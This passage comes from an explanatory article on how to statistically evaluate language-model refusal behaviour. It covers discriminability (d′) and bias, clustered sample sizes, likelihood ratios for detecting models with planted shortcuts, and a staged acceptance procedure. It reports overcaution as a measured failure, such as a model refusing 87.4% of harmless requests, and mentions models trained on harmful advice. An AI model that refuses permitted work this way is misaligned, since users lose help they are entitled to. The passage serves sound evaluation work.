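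These formulas can change how a published improvement looks. Kim and Kim compared training on a refusal sentence plus a reason with training on specific reasons alone. For their Llama model, d′ on AdvBench and XSTest's safe prompts was 1.8 with the refusal sentence and 2.6 without it. For Mistral, d′ was 2.3 and 2.5, a difference that could come from rounding in the published rates, but c rose from −1.2 to −0.3. Both models answered many more harmless prompts without the refusal sentence, but Mistral may have done so mainly because it was less likely to refuse prompts of any kind.

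A model that refuses nearly all harmful requests can also be poor at separating them from harmless ones. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models, some both with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 655 harmful and 1,319 harmless OR-Bench requests. With text alone, Qwen3.5-9B without reasoning refused 99.2% of the harmful requests, the highest rate in the study, but also 87.4% of the harmless ones, for a d′ of about 1.3. InternVL3.5-8B with reasoning refused 76.8% of the harmful requests and 3.5% of the harmless ones, for a d′ of about 2.5. InternVL distinguished the two kinds much better, but a developer might still reject it because it answered almost a quarter of the harmful requests.

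The distinction matters because readiness to refuse is easier to change than separation. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt, each at three levels of clarity. Every model was more ready to refuse when the prompt emphasised refusal than when it emphasised answering. Clearer prompts lowered average c from 0.51 to 0.36, but d′ stayed between 2.35 and 2.41. The evidence is weak for three of the models, which answered only 28 to 30 requests each and whose automatic labels agreed with a human rater only 69% of the time. Overall, the results suggest that a new system prompt may fix a badly placed threshold, but poor separation probably needs more training.

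A keyword rule can achieve a high d′ if only the harmful requests contain the keywords, so a high d′ doesn't show that refusals depend on harm. Gupta and Tanwisuth also warn that d′ depends on which requests the tester uses. If A's contrast items are about the held-out typologies, its d′ there is z(0.62) − z(0.42) = 0.5, far below its 2.1 on ordinary harmful prompts. B's is still 2.8. Developers should therefore calculate d′ separately for each test, using harmful and harmless requests on the same subjects and in the same format. The pair score is useful alongside d′ because it shows whether the model handled both requests in a pair correctly.

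### How precise are the results?

Comparisons are more precise when both sets of results come from the same requests. This applies when comparing two models, one model before and after training, or original and reworded versions of each request. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends taking the difference between the two results for each request and calculating the uncertainty from those differences.

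Suppose an old model refuses 166 of 200 reworded harmful requests and a new one refuses 176, an improvement of 5 percentage points. If the models were tested on different requests, the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about −2 to 12 points, so the new model might be no better. If they were tested on the same 200 requests, and only the new model refused 14 of them and only the old model refused 4, the interval narrows to about 1 to 9 points, because requests that both models refused or both answered no longer add noise.

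Testers also need to account for similarity among requests. Two prompts about romance scams are likely to get the same treatment from a model, so the second adds less information than a prompt about something else. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies a standard correction to safety tests:

effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of prompts, m is the average number per group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. Suppose 200 prompts cover five typologies, an average of 40 each. If ρ is 0.2, the effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 39 × 0.2) ≈ 23. If the model refuses 90% of the prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points, compared with 4 for 200 independent prompts.

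Adding prompts about the same five typologies barely increases the effective sample size. A thousand such prompts would have an effective size of only 24 or 25, while 200 prompts spread over 40 typologies would have an effective size of 111. The typology is therefore the main sampling unit, and developers who want a more precise result should add typologies before they add prompts.

The correlation varies so much that testers should measure it for their own data. In *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions for each underlying rule, the within-rule correlation was around 0.9. Correcting for it widened a typical margin of error from 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points, so the benchmark could not distinguish three leading models with similar scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) examined score differences between pairs of models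 on a general-knowledge benchmark. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, because a subject that is hard for one model is often hard for the other, and taking the difference removes this shared difficulty.

Repeated replies to the same prompt also form a group. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, collected 2,400 replies, about 20 per prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the replies carried about as much information as 407 independent ones. Testers can account for both kinds of grouping by resampling whole typologies, with all their prompts and replies, and seeing how much the result changes. This works poorly with only five typologies. The software library *evalci* (2026) supports paired and clustered comparisons.

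A model that refuses all 60 independent harmful requests in a test may still answer others. If it would answer 5% of such requests in general, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.95^60, or 4.6%, so the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is just under 5%. If the requests cover only five typologies, and results within a typology have a correlation ρ of 0.2, the 60 requests count as about 19 independent ones and the bound rises to roughly 15%. The tester has to estimate ρ from other tests, because a test with no failures can't be used to estimate it.

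*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats acceptance as a statistical test that assumes at the start that the model fails too often. The developer certifies the model only if the data are strong enough to reject that assumption, so a small test with no clear result never counts as a pass. The developer can make two errors: certifying an unsafe model or withholding a safe one.

A small test can limit the risk of certifying an unsafe model only by rejecting many safe ones. If the rule is "no failures in 60 independent requests", a model with a true failure rate of 5% passes about 5% of the time, but a model with a rate of 2% passes only 30% of the time. If the rule instead allows up to eight failures in 300 requests, the first model passes about 3% of the time and the second about 85%.

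### How strongly does a result favour a shortcut?

Developers who have validated their tests on models with planted shortcuts can measure how much each result should change their minds. The likelihood ratio is

LR = P(result | shortcut) / P(result | no shortcut)

The odds of a shortcut after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the result. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, so the result is no evidence either way.

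In the earlier validation example, the contrast set flagged 9 of 10 models with a planted alarming word and 2 of 20 balanced models, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.1 = 9. The paraphrase test flagged 7 of 10 and 3 of 20, for a ratio of 0.7 / 0.15 = 4.7. A pass can also be evidence, but only about a cue that the test can detect. For the planted closing sentence, the contrast set flagged 1 of 10 models, the same rate as for balanced models. A pass therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.9 = 1 and is no evidence about whether a model relies on that cue.

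If both tests flag a model, the developer can multiply their likelihood ratios, 9 and 4.7, only if the tests are independent among models with the shortcut and also among models without it. Both tests involve alarming words, so they will often make the same mistakes. The developer can instead count how often both tests flag the same model. Suppose both flagged 7 of the 10 planted models and 2 of the 20 balanced ones. The joint likelihood ratio is then 0.7 / 0.1 = 7. If the developer initially put the chance of a shortcut at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, it is now 64%. Multiplying the separate ratios would have given a joint ratio of 42 and a chance of 91%.

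Results on five kinds of harm may be closer to one piece of evidence than to five. In a study of ten languages, Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that models that refused one kind of harm generally refused others, and that a single underlying factor explained much of the variation between models. The pattern was clear in their main data set but only borderline in a second one.

A correlation between test results across all models doesn't show how far the likelihood ratios overlap, because models with a shortcut will tend to fail several tests and models without one will tend to pass them. The correlation has to be measured within each group. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found a similar problem with repeated judgments by language models. The judgments of two models seemed much more strongly correlated than those of the rest, but the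 difference disappeared when the analysis separated correct items from incorrect ones.

With only 10 planted models and 20 balanced ones, all these ratios are rough. They also describe planted shortcuts, which may be easier to detect than natural ones. Developers should therefore check whether the decision stays the same across a range of plausible ratios and starting odds.

### What the two errors cost

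Accepting a model that relies on a shortcut may mean that fraudsters get help and honest users get refusals. Rejecting a model that tracks harm wastes training and delays a useful product. Let p be the probability that the model has a serious shortcut, C₁ the cost of accepting it if it does, and C₂ the cost of rejecting it if it does not. Accepting has the lower expected cost if p · C₁ < (1 − p) · C₂, which gives

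p < C₂ / (C₁ + C₂)

If wrongly accepting the model is 20 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, the developer should accept it only if p, the probability that accepting it would be wrong, is below 1/21, or 4.8%. If wrongly accepting it is 50 times as bad, the limit is 2.0%.

Suppose a model passes both the contrast set and the paraphrase test. In the validation example, 1 of the 10 planted models and 17 of the 20 balanced ones would have passed both, so the joint likelihood ratio is 0.1 / 0.85 = 0.12. From a starting probability of 20%, p falls to 2.9%, which is low enough to accept the model at a cost ratio of 20 but not at 50. Treating the tests as independent would give 1.0%, and the developer would wrongly accept the model at a cost ratio of 50 too.

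The consequences of errors also affect the minimum score for each test. A bank's fraud helpline has many honest users who mention scams, so its developer may want a higher minimum for contrast items about fraud. A public assistant that strangers can question in any language needs a high minimum for obfuscated inputs.

### An ordered procedure

The following procedure combines these methods with the tests described earlier. It is not an established standard, and developers should choose their own minimums.

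1. **Fix the plan.** Before testing, the developer writes down the refusal policy, the intended users, the tests, the minimums and the number of typologies. The plan also states which results will lead to each of four outcomes: accept, accept for a limited domain, retrain or undecided.
2. **Check the measurements.** The tests should detect planted shortcuts, the surface baseline should do poorly on them, the model should be able to read the obfuscated inputs, and human labels should confirm the judge's error rates. If a required test fails these checks and the developer can't repair it, the outcome is undecided.
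3. **Compare each result with its minimum.** A result is a pass if its whole confidence interval is at or above the minimum, a failure if the whole interval is below it, and unclear otherwise.
4. **Retrain after a general failure.** A clear failure on ordinary harmful prompts or across most domains means that the model needs more training. The pattern of refusals on harmless requests suggests which cue to address. If separation is good and only readiness to refuse is wrong, the developer can try a new system prompt first and repeat the tests.
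5. **Consider a limited domain.** If clear failures occur only in some domains or formats, the developer can accept the model for a domain where it passes every test, provided that the product can keep other requests out.
6. **Otherwise, accept or wait.** The developer accepts the model if every required result is a pass. If there is no clear failure but at least one result is unclear, the outcome is undecided.

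The plan should include the model's settings because they can change the result. One of Kaplan's models had trained on medical advice that was three-quarters harmful. When it reasoned before answering, it did about as well on the self-interest questions as a copy trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave good answers 30 percentage points less often. A developer who tested it only with reasoning on should not accept it for use with reasoning off.

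Here is how the procedure works for models A and B. The 90% intervals assume 200 requests per test and a within-typology correlation of 0.2, and they leave a 5% chance of error on each side.

| Test | Minimum | A, five typologies | B, five typologies | B, 40 typologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmful prompts refused | 90% | 85–99% | 85–99% | 93–99% |
| Held-out typologies refused | 80% | 45–77% | 75–96% | 84–94% |
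| Readable obfuscated inputs refused | 80% | 38–71% | 73–95% | 82–92% |
| Contrast items answered | 85% | 41–73% | 79–98% | 88–96% |

Five typologies are enough to reject A, which clearly fails three tests, but too few to accept B, so the outcome for B is undecided even though all four of its scores are above the minimums. If B got the same scores on 40 typologies, it would pass every test and the developer could accept it.

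Small tests often give an undecided result. Kaplan's 35 harmful requests could reliably detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points in the refusal rate. The developer can collect more data but should fix the size of the second sample in advance, because adding requests until the model passes would make a wrong acceptance much more likely.

The developer must also list the possible limited domains before seeing the results. Suppose an inadequate model has a 5% chance of passing the tests in any one domain. If the developer then checks ten independent domains, the chance that the model passes in at least one is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Each listed domain needs enough typologies of its own, and the developer should confirm a pass with new requests. The restriction must also be enforceable. A bank could limit a model to plain English questions from its fraud staff by controlling access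 and blocking other formats, but an instruction in the system prompt might not keep other requests out.

After retraining, the developer needs new test requests and, for the held-out test, typologies the model has not seen. If the developer added the old failures to the training data, success on them may only show that the model learned those examples. Even if not, a developer who tries ten versions on the same test and keeps the best one will probably overestimate how well that version works. A final set of requests that nobody uses until the last version is ready avoids both problems.
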